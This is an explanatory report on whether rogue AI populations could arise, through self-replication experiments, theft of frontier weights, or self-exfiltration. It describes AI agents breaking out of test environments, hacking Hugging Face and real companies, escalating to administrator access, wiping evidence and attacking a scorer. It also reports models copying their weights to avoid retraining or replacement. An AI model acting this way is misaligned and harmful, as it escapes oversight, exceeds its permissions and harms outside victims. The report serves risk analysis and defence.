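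If self-replication has to include the weights, at most five machines in the network could have held a complete member of the population. The rest would have depended on those five or on a machine outside the network. As Guan and colleagues stress, the worm has no single point of failure, because an agent that loses contact with one model can turn to another. But if defenders found and cleaned every GPU machine, the other copies would be unable to plan anything, and an ordinary office network may have very few GPU machines.

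The agent also had help with the copying. On its own, it kept making errors when installing software on unfamiliar systems, so the researchers wrote tools that did most of the copying and left the model to deal with whatever went wrong. With these tools, it placed a copy on 88 per cent of the machines it controlled.

Guan and colleagues conclude that the software around a model limits its self-replication more than the model's own ability does. They used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU. If they are right, better software could make old models better replicators without any new release, and the open-model lag would be a weaker guide to the danger than it seems. But somebody still has to write that software. This team included specialists from several institutions, and it has withheld the code and many details of the design.

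The worm's clearest weakness was its slow spread. It took about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. WannaCry, by comparison, hit hundreds of thousands of computers within days in 2017. But unlike WannaCry, the worm could read a public warning about a new flaw and exploit the flaw. On test machines with flaws disclosed after the model's training ended, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

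Several times, the agent rewrote its own code after an attempt failed. The researchers had expected that any safety mechanism the agent could reach might not last, so they enforced containment from outside the virtual machines. A person who launched such an agent with a built-in stopping date could not be sure that every copy would keep that date.

### Televisions instead of data centres

GPU servers are fairly scarce, and their owners often watch them closely. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, asked whether a rogue AI population could run on cheap household devices instead. The two researchers, who work at Anthropic, published several experiments on 12 October 2026, each covering a different part of the question.

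One experiment ran a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No box had enough memory for the whole model, so each held a small part and passed its results to the next. The model generated 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, an agent that had to write 100,000 tokens to take over one new device would need about three days.

The model did not copy itself in this experiment. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, the researchers divided up the model and installed the pieces by hand. The experiment shows that such devices can run a fairly capable model together, and how slowly they run it.

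The same article estimates what a large botnet could do. Kimwolf, made up largely of such boxes and cheap routers, had more than two million devices at its peak. In groups of 15, they could run about 133,000 copies of the model at once and produce a combined 80,000 tokens a second, about as much as 40 of Nvidia's H100 processors. At 0.39 tokens a second each, the copies would produce only 52,000, so the estimate presumably assumes some gain in efficiency.

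Renting 40 H100s costs between $100 and $160 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues quote, so two million hijacked television boxes would provide very little computing power. They would instead be useful to a rogue population because they are scattered across two million homes and no company could switch them off.

A single box can do much less. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) put a one-billion-parameter model on a small computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, the same amount as one of Anthropic's boxes, and gave it three household devices to control. The model followed his rules but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This is only an anecdote from one evening with one old model, but it gives an idea of how far the models that fit on one such device are from running a hacking campaign.

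### Installing models on strange hardware

Zhou and Freeman also tested whether a small model could set up another model on hardware it had not seen before. This is difficult because each combination of processor, operating system and software fails in its own way. Qwen3.5-9B, which has nine billion parameters, got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware, including a small hobbyist board, a Mac and a gaming computer.

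The small model's success rate improved when it left notes for later copies of itself. The first generation completed the setup task 45 per cent of the time. Later generations, which could read about their predecessors' mistakes, succeeded between 61 and 84 per cent of the time, although the weights had not changed. The researchers also let the small model consult Claude Opus 4.8, but 华尔街见闻 reports that this made no difference because the small model couldn't formulate useful questions.

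A population that encounters many kinds of device could get better at installing itself without any training if its members can pass on their notes, which could make defense harder. But the experiment covered only six generations on a setup task, and bad notes can spread as easily as good ones.

### The eight-device test

In the experiment that drew most of the headlines, Zhou and Freeman tested the steps together. They built a closed network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and infected one of them. The agent had to find the others, copy its files to them, set up a working model on each and start the next generation. GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. None of the other open-weight models they tested completed the cycle, and the small ones had trouble carrying out the steps in sequence.

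GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model that Meta published in 2024, on the devices instead of copying itself. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout because the imitation devices were too small for it. The copies of Llama could answer requests, but the decisions about where to spread next came from the server, so switching off the server would have stopped the worm.

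The test also didn't require the agent to hack into anything, because the devices accepted connections without a login. Some cheap home devices may do the same, but not all do, so Zhou and Freeman describe the result as an upper limit on how well the agent would do in the real world.

They also forecast that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, one with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026. They call this a rough estimate. At the beginning of December, there was still time for the forecast to come true.

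Its pace is plausible. GLM-5.2 did about as well on short hacking tasks as a closed model from February 2026. A small model that matched GLM-5.2 in December would be about ten months behind the frontier, which fits Epoch AI's finding that models for consumer graphics cards trail by a year or less. Small models have also already come close on a different test. Qwen3.6-27B, which is under the 30-billion limit, completed the whole process in Palisade's experiments five months before Anthropic published its own experiments. Palisade's targets were servers with powerful GPUs, where a standard installation usually works, and a single success was enough.

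Even if the forecast is right, a rogue population on television boxes would also need the small model to run on the devices it captured. That means pooling about 15 of them, keeping them connected and waiting most of an hour for each page of text. Zhou and Freeman expect small replicators that carry their own weights to become possible "soon after" the forecast date, with the population doubling every few days. At one doubling every three days, a single group of 15 boxes would take seven weeks to grow to the size of Kimwolf, if nobody interfered and there were enough vulnerable boxes.

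### The critics

Some practitioners thought Anthropic had claimed far too much. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports the most detailed objections, which came from Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ. He pointed out that Anthropic's own test software had launched the agents, and that the researchers had told them to spread and had deliberately removed the need to log in. In his view, Anthropic had set the experiment up to succeed and still hadn't demonstrated the claim in the headline.

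The Dispute Index reports that Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, an AI researcher, and Brandon Vigliarolo of the technology site The Register raised similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was more sympathetic and took the post as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what models can do.

The post already describes the missing login and the separate server, and it includes the sentence "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", which Saxton quotes. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether these results justify warning that small models may be months away from replicating on household devices.

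Kurtzer is right that none of Anthropic's experiments showed a model copying itself. Each tested part of the process under favourable conditions, and the parts may be harder to combine than they look. Small models had trouble combining them on the eight-device test. His complaint about the missing login is weaker, because other studies cover that step. Palisade's agents and the Canadian worm had to break into their targets, and Kimwolf's operators captured two million devices without needing an AI. Anthropic's results are most useful as evidence about installation, which is also where most of Palisade's runs failed.

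### No defenders, and no long runs

None of the three studies included defenders, which is a more serious problem. Air and colleagues used simple targets without the firewalls, limits on repeated requests or intrusion detection that a company would normally have, and login details were easier to find than on most real servers. In Guan and colleagues' network, every machine had at least one weakness and could be reached from every other, and none had antivirus software. Guan and colleagues say their results do not measure whether an agent could find rare weak machines among many secure ones or survive while someone tried to remove it.

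The researchers reply that the experiment tested whether an agent can work out how to break into varied machines and keep itself running. They also left out anything that would help the worm avoid detection, so it made no attempt to hide. Active defences would certainly have lowered the 62 per cent, but a worm built to hide might have offset some of that drop. Nobody has published a test of such a worm against active defences.

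Palisade responds similarly to the worry about suspicious traffic. Air and colleagues accept that a replicating agent leaves signs, such as huge file transfers and sudden GPU use. But their agents moved the files in several different ways, and companies that run AI models routinely transfer files this large. An unexpected 119-gigabyte transfer would look odd at a dental practice but perhaps not at an AI start-up. Companies that run AI models also own many of the GPUs that a rogue AI population would need.

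Very little is known about survival over longer periods. The network runs lasted seven days, and Palisade stopped its chain in less than three hours. Over months, owners would replace machines, install updates and notice their electricity bills, and security companies would learn to recognise the agent. A population would have to find new machines faster than it lost old ones. The agents also took all their computing power from machines the researchers had provided, so the studies did not test whether a population could earn money and rent it.

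### Being able to replicate and being inclined to

All three studies measured capability (whether an agent can replicate when it tries), not inclination (whether it would try without being told to). Air and colleagues draw the same distinction and review several earlier experiments on inclination.

In a 2025 experiment, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when researchers put them under operational pressure and gave them access to a cluster of machines. Such clusters exist to run extra copies of programs, so the models may have treated copying as part of the task. In a 2024 experiment, some frontier models tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that they would be replaced. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents describing plans to retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its weights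 in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, against 0.5 per cent in a control condition.

In all of these experiments, the researchers set up a situation that gave the model a reason to copy itself. AISI reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though the models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. Air and colleagues worry that spontaneous attempts will appear as developers train models to pursue longer goals, since an agent that stays running has more time to finish its task, but this is still a prediction.

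On the open route, a population could begin without any such inclination, because a person can supply the instruction. In Palisade's chain, each copy passed the original instruction to the next word for word, so the copies would still have it even if the person who wrote it lost interest, went to prison or died. If a copy refused, that branch of the chain would end, as happened in many of Palisade's runs, but someone could train the refusals out before launch.

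Copies might not follow an inherited instruction for long. If they also inherit notes, as in Anthropic's setup experiment, each generation would start from a different text, and the notes could come to influence the copies more than the original instruction does. The longest chain of copies in any of these studies was seven generations.

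## How likely is it that frontier weights are stolen or leaked?

Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of frontier weights from the company that trained them. This is only mildly reassuring, because the attackers best able to steal weights are also best able to keep the theft secret. Anthropic, which publishes unusually detailed security goals, aims to stop most attackers but does not promise to stop a powerful state that targets it. The chance of a theft therefore depends mostly on how often such states try and whether insiders help them.

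### Five classes of attacker

Much of the discussion of weight theft uses a framework from RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND divided attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defined a security level (SL) to match each class. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, set out the definitions in full:

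| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access |
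| SL4 | Leading state hackers on ordinary operations | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

Insiders share a class with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment. A disgruntled researcher has little money but may start with access that a gang would spend months trying to get. The step from SL3 to SL4 matters because the top cyber powers can each year run more than 100 of the kind of operation SL4 is meant to stop, so a developer could face one without being any government's highest priority.

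To decide which defences belonged at each level, RAND listed 38 methods of attack, from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It consulted 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies, about which attackers could use each method. Eight were probably infeasible for the first three classes of attacker but feasible for states. A company could therefore be well defended against criminals and have no protection against those eight.

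The requirements rise steeply with each security level. At SL3, few people have access to the weights, and they work through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave, along with four independent layers of security. SL5 requires eight layers, and all copies of the weights except those in production use must stay on a network with no outside connection.

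The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 required, but not on the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Two well-informed people could therefore give very different estimates of how likely a state is to steal the same company's weights.

In 2024 RAND said that SL5 was not yet achievable, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers could build SL5 facilities now with proven technology. The design uses devices that let data pass in only one direction, and software simple enough that engineers can prove important parts of it correct. But such a facility would have limited connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on entry, so it suits a finished model that a government uses for national security or emergencies.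 A company that is still training a model, or selling it to millions of customers, would struggle to do most of its work there.

### What developers say they can stop

Anthropic published a report on its current security standard, ASL-3, in May 2025. The policy behind the standard requires the company's models to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes the list of attackers that the standard covered, which included criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. The policy excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, as well as about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. This level of protection is close to SL3.

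The same critique argues that Anthropic probably fell short of even this, because the promise about corporate spies would cover teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Such a promise would be hard to keep, since Anthropic runs its models partly on computers owned by Amazon and Google.

Anthropic says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it will maintain its protections but "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". It recommends stronger security for the industry than it claims for itself. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends that developers meet SL4 and guard against insiders, including the chief executive.

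Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in April 2026. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company's exposure had been growing faster than its defences, partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It also reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. These changes are real improvements, but they also suggest that the weights were easier to reach before.

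The company's progress towards isolated networks has been mixed. In May it doubted that they would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had given less attention to the physical security that those environments would also need.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, puts frontier developers at roughly SL3. It notes that Anthropic has adopted some SL4 measures, such as allowing only approved programs to run. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave, but it does this through its network, while SL4 requires hardware limits. *After Mythos*, from the think tank IAPS, is more pessimistic. It describes most frontier companies as vulnerable to highly capable criminals as well as states, which would place them below SL3. Both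 judgements come from outsiders, and the companies keep most of the relevant details secret, for good reason.

Other developers' commitments are harder to assess. OpenAI's policy requires extra security for any model that reaches, or is forecast to reach, its "Critical" capability level, even if the company never releases it. The essay criticizes OpenAI for leaving the measures and their timing vague or unstated. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes another company's pledge to make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers and "eventually" for states. The pledge would take effect only once the company saw evidence of dangerous abilities in its models, and the reviewers gave it no credit for measurable security targets. Some developers have made no public security commitments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

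This variation raises the overall risk, because a thief who would settle for any frontier model can attack the developer with the weakest protection.

### What has got out so far

The public record contained no confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, and news coverage from 2026 does not appear to include one either. People sometimes cite incidents that only resemble theft as examples of it. These incidents differ in what the outsiders obtained, and most importantly in whether the outsiders could run the model without its developer.

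The closest cases to a theft of frontier weights are two early leaks. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within weeks somebody had posted them publicly online. In January 2024 a Mistral model with performance close to GPT-4's appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. In both cases outsiders got a complete, working model, but the leaker didn't have to break into the developer's systems because the developer had already shared the weights outside the company.

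These leaks help show what happens when a developer shares a model, but they are a poor guide to how well a modern developer could defend one it keeps to itself. RAND treats running a model on a customer's own premises as a separate environment that needs its own protection, and any partner that holds the weights is another place a thief could steal them from.

Unauthorised use differs from weight theft because the developer can end it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's service. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was reachable for about two of them. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.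 The contractors could send requests to the model, but nobody took its weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which appears to describe the same breach, reports that the group got in on the day Anthropic gave its first partners access.

Two other incidents exposed information about models, but not the models themselves. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private details of the company's technology, which could help an attacker plan a later theft. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. That code doesn't contain a model, because Claude Code sends requests to one on Anthropic's servers.

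*US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that American security agencies warned in September that Chinese companies were distilling American models. Distillation doesn't involve taking the weights, so it isn't weight theft. The attack on Hugging Face that *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts wasn't a theft of OpenAI's weights by outsiders either.

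### Why the empty record is weak evidence

A thief who steals weights copies them, so the originals stay on the owner's disk. The owner learns of the theft only if it notices the intrusion or the transfer, or if the thief uses the model in a way that reveals the theft. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Advanced intruders usually stay in a network for years before anyone finds them.

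A company that discovers a theft may keep it quiet to protect its reputation or an investigation. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a policy proposal, would classify unauthorised copying of a powerful model's weights as a "critical safety incident". If every developer had to disclose such incidents publicly, the lack of reported thefts would be stronger evidence that none had happened, though developers could still miss some. Anthropic learned about the contractors using Mythos Preview from an outside tip, after the access had been open for weeks.

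A small calculation shows how much the silence should change anyone's mind. Let *p* be the chance, judged before looking at the record, that a theft has already happened. Let *d* be the chance that a theft would have become public by now. Once the record turns out to be empty, the chance that a theft has happened falls to

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

Suppose *p* is 30 per cent. If the likely thief is a careful intelligence service and *d* is only 10 per cent, the empty record lowers the estimate only slightly, to 28 per cent. If the likely thief is a criminal who would sell the file or post it online, *d* might be 90 per cent, and the estimate falls to 4 per cent. These inputs are invented, but the contrast between the two kinds of thief doesn't depend on the exact values.

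The record is weak evidence about whether a government already holds stolen frontier weights. It is better evidence about whether such weights are circulating among criminals or hobbyists, because a file that many people can download does not stay secret, as Meta found out with LLaMA. Unlike theft by a government, that kind of circulation would put a frontier model in the hands of many people who could launch a rogue AI, and it probably hasn't happened yet.

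### What makes weights hard to take

Three things protect weights in particular: their large file size, limits on outgoing data, and the small number of people with access.

A model's large size makes it harder to steal when the developer limits how fast data can leave its systems. Copying a two-terabyte model takes about two days at 100 megabits per second, but about six months if only one megabit per second can leave unnoticed. By then the developer would have had many chances to detect the theft, and open-weight models might have nearly caught up with the stolen one. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) argues that compression could weaken this protection by making weights easier to steal.

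RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some thought such limits were an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive. Limiting outgoing data is difficult partly because a company selling access to a model has to send out huge amounts of it every day as answers. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. Such checks could make it harder to hide other data among the answers, though Anthropic hasn't shown that they would catch a thief.

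The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could be secure only if that number fell to a few dozen at most, while others thought so large a cut was unnecessary or unworkable. A company can avoid part of this trade-off between security and access by letting researchers use a model through a restricted program that never gives them the weights, since most researchers need to run or adjust the model and very few need to copy it.

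Other protections are less mature. In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data protected even while using it, but it was not yet ready for everyday use. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still listed it as a project for the future. For that paper, more than 20 leaders and experts from AI companies, government and elsewhere ranked ways of improving AI security. They placed confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights eighth. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services, which gives them some interest in showing that much remains to be done.

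Several trends make theft easier. Developers run their models in more data centres, which means more copies, more equipment and more staff to trust. Anthropic added physical security to its goals in October because it was building its own data centres. Companies also give AI agents access to internal systems, and an attacker could take over an agent's account. AI has given attackers better tools too. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. Defenders can use the same AI to find their own flaws first, but they have to fix all the important ones, while a thief may need only a few that work together.

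Weights are easier to guard than algorithmic insights, the techniques that make a model better or cheaper to train. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied the theft of these insights, which can leak through a conversation at a conference or a glance at a laptop screen. The experts they consulted worried most about human sources. A thief who gets only the insights still has to train a model, so this kind of theft can't start a rogue population directly. But it could help another developer catch up, and a spy who can get the insights easily may see less need to risk trying to steal the weights.

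### A smaller target and a bigger prize

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model that was stronger than Anthropic's released models in August. Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions that it trains and tests but does not intend to release.

Keeping a model internal gives attackers fewer ways to reach it. Customers can't send it malicious requests, partners don't hold copies on their premises, and the developer doesn't need to run it in every region where it does business. A developer with only one or two locations to protect can protect them better. An internal model is also less exposed to contractors like those who gained access to Mythos Preview, provided that the developer doesn't give them access for testing or labelling.

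But the model is also worth more to a thief, because it has a longer lead over downloadable models. It may also be more dangerous than a public model of equal ability. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists internal models that would be especially bad to lose: versions without safeguards, versions trained to be better at hacking, and versions that researchers have taught to misbehave so that they can study the behaviour. Someone who stole a version without safeguards wouldn't have to train the refusals away.

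An internal model can also be less well guarded than its value warrants. Researchers want to modify it, connect it to other systems and make new versions, and each version is another large file to store and track. RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the common ways around strong security. The essay warns that companies may never evaluate some internal versions, and so would have no reason to increase security for those versions. It proposes that developers keep a full inventory of internal models and protect the riskier ones well enough to stop an ordinary state operation, which would mean SL4.

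Which effect is stronger depends on who the thief is. Opportunistic criminals use whatever opening they find, so fewer openings probably mean fewer successful thefts. A state can spend a year looking for an opening and will care more about how valuable the weights are. Keeping the best models internal therefore probably lowers the risk from criminals and raises the share of the remaining risk that comes from states. Delaying a model's release also gives any thief more time to steal it while it is still ahead of what the public can use.

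### Estimates of the chance

None of the works on weight security discussed above estimates the probability that somebody will steal a frontier model in a given year. RAND's 2024 feasibility scores come closest. For each class of attacker, experts rated each of the 38 methods from 1 to 5 for how likely a single operation was to succeed with it. They assumed a target with only the basic protections of SL1, except where a method was aimed at a specific defence, and they counted a method as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if many steps remained. Because of these assumptions, nobody can convert the scores into a probability of theft from a company near SL3.

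The scenario forecast AI 2027 describes Chinese agents stealing a leading American model in early 2027, but it doesn't give the theft a probability. Participants in Gekker and colleagues' ranking gave top priority to a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging important AI systems. The ranking reflects how much they thought such a strategy would matter and doesn't estimate the likelihood of a theft.

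Without a published figure, the best available approach is to see what the answer depends on. Suppose that states direct five serious operations a year at the weights of frontier models, across all developers. The chance that at least one succeeds would then be:

| Chance that one operation succeeds | Within one year | Within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 14% |
| 5% | 23% | 54% |
| 20% | 67% | 96% |

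All these inputs are guesses, and the calculation treats the operations as independent, which they wouldn't be. Thieves who fail at one developer may reuse what they learned at another, while a detected attempt may lead every developer to tighten its security.

Still, the table implies that a theft within three years is very unlikely only if states rarely try, or if a year's work by 100 specialists almost always fails against a company near SL3. By definition, SL3 isn't designed to stop operations of that size, so the second condition needs an argument, though some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures were enough against everyone. The first condition might hold if governments think they can get what they want from distillation, stolen ideas or their own researchers.

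It therefore seems quite possible that a state will steal frontier weights within a few years, and one may already have done so. Stolen weights are less likely to end up on the open internet, because the thief would have to either publish them deliberately or fail to keep them secure. A government that steals a two-terabyte file has to protect it from its own insiders, its contractors and other governments, and it may be no better at this than the company it stole from.

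## Could a population begin without a human thief?

In principle, a population could begin without a human thief. A frontier model could copy out its own weights, which researchers call self-exfiltration. An agent running on a frontier model could also leave those weights in place and install a downloadable model on machines it has broken into. Or it could copy only its instructions and have every copy send its questions to a model that a company still hosts. In 2026 frontier agents broke into real companies without anyone intending it, but no developer has reported a model copying out its own weights.

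### What self-exfiltration would take

Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* defines self-exfiltration as an AI stealing its weights and running them on an external server. The second step matters because the weights do nothing until a computer runs them.

An agent normally types commands into one computer, often a sealed test environment, while its weights are on other servers that produce its output. To escape, it would have to get into those servers, read the weights, decrypt them if necessary, and send them past any limits on outgoing data. It would also need an outside machine with enough memory and suitable software, and some way to keep that machine running. It would also need a reason to do all this, such as a task it could finish only by staying active.

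A model trying to steal its own weights faces most of the same obstacles as a human thief. It has some of an insider's advantages, since it already runs on the company's hardware, and hundreds of copies can look for a weakness at once. But its developer can record every command it gives and read much of its reasoning, which no employer can do with a disgruntled researcher.

### The Hugging Face incident

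In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and of an internal research model that it had trained to be unusually persistent. The test, ExploitGym, gives a model a software flaw to turn into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability and had given them no direct internet access.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents looked for another way to pass and found previously unknown flaws in a shared service that supplied them with software packages. From 8 July they used the service to reach the internet and leave each other messages.

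Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, using login details they had found online and weaknesses in the company's systems. They ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They got from one such process to administrator access on several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its security team stopped it, used open models to help reconstruct it, and announced it on 16 July. At that point, Hugging Face knew that AI agents were responsible but not which model powered them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI received an alert about odd activity in its own network on 19 July. It made the connection the next day, after finding login details in the agents' files that Hugging Face had already replaced.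 OpenAI stopped the tests, locked down the research model's weights by 23 July, and ended all training and use of that model on 25 July.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. On 27 June its staff traced suspicious network scanning to the same test and decided to let it continue. A week later the agents' activity crashed the package service. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed some of the holes and resumed testing on 7 July, the day before the agents got back online.

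In a later outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to the others.

Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, whereas OpenAI (2026) had first announced that the models broke in to get the test's solutions. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes that proved success, but they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the codes. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.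 They did not check OpenAI's own report.

### How close the agents came to escaping

OpenAI has not reported that any weights left its systems. Its account of the stolen login details, code and test data is long and specific. Nothing in it suggests that the agents copied a model, though this is weaker evidence than an explicit finding that they did not.

The agents left a small program on Hugging Face's machines that fetched their commands every five seconds and sent back the results. The model that chose the commands stayed on OpenAI's hardware. Once OpenAI stopped running the model, the program would have had no new commands to carry out. The attack wound down before that, as many of the agents' test runs ended, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish.

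The largest file that OpenAI describes the agents moving was 731 megabytes, and they brought it into OpenAI's network. A two-terabyte model is about 2,700 times as large, and they would have had to send it out. But the agents had been online for 11 days when the 19 July alert arrived, and sending two terabytes at 100 megabits per second takes less than two days. If they had reached the weights and found a connection that fast, only an alarm triggered by the transfer itself would have stopped them in time.

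They also got deeper into OpenAI's systems than the attack on Hugging Face required. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make themselves administrators again. They then obtained access tokens for the systems that store OpenAI's secrets and manage its cloud identities. It is unclear whether that could have led them to any weights.

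OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of models' reasoning. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would make a slow escape much harder for agents that reveal their plans in their reasoning, although OpenAI designed the test of its monitor after it knew what to look for.

### Anthropic's incidents and the wider search

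The incidents Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, and a fourth it added in September, were less elaborate. In all four, Anthropic had told a Claude model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In each run, one agent worked alone for 10 to 34 hours. One model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Another stopped when it realised its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns from points in the same transcript.

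Anthropic was most worried by Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Along the way, it needed a phone number to register an email address. It tried to buy a number with other people's payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency, but both attempts failed, so it found a free email service. A rogue agent would need to be much better at getting money.

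Anthropic first thought that its models had attacked real targets because they believed everything was simulated. It later concluded that they had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a recreation of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

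These events are rare per run but less rare per developer. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no comparable cases beyond the four incidents, which comprised seven runs. OpenAI is still finding new cases in its search. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had used public data on American government sites in unexpected ways. The research lab Transluce separately found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department site. Australia's prime minister revealed that OpenAI had breached a government site in June, according to *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals* (Zimmermann, 2026).

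Something similar happened in tests by Britain's AISI. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol acted against real people and organisations, including by trying to trick people into adding malware to an open-source project. Fortune (2026) reports that the Mythos agents also made fake profiles and wiped evidence of their actions.

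### Breaking in, breaking out and escaping

Sourbut's four types of rogue activity help to separate what these agents did from what a rogue population would need.

| Type | What it involves | Known cases |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | An agent enters a system without permission | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face; Claude models at several companies |
| Breaking out | An agent gets past the barriers around its test environment | OpenAI's agents |
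| Full escape | A model runs where its developer can't switch it off | None |
| Insider infiltration | An AI inside an organisation uses its position against that organisation | None |

Anthropic's models did not have to escape containment to break into other systems, because no containment was in place. Their incidents are therefore good evidence of what some models do without containment, but not of whether a model can defeat it.

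Insider infiltration could produce ungoverned agents without any weights leaving the company. Redwood Research argues that an AI running in its developer's own data centre with the controls disabled could be substantially worse than one that escapes, because it might have far more computing power and could interfere with the company's work. The agents that made themselves administrators at OpenAI had gone part of the way towards this, but OpenAI does not describe them starting hidden copies of the model, and the company could still turn off the machines.

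Some experts object to calling any of this "rogue". Oli Buckley, a professor of cyber security, does so in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI*, and a commentator quoted in Fortune said Anthropic's agents had simply done what people told them to. The objection is fair for exercises that told Claude to attack and set no limits on where. It fits the OpenAI case less well, because many of those agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and joined in anyway.

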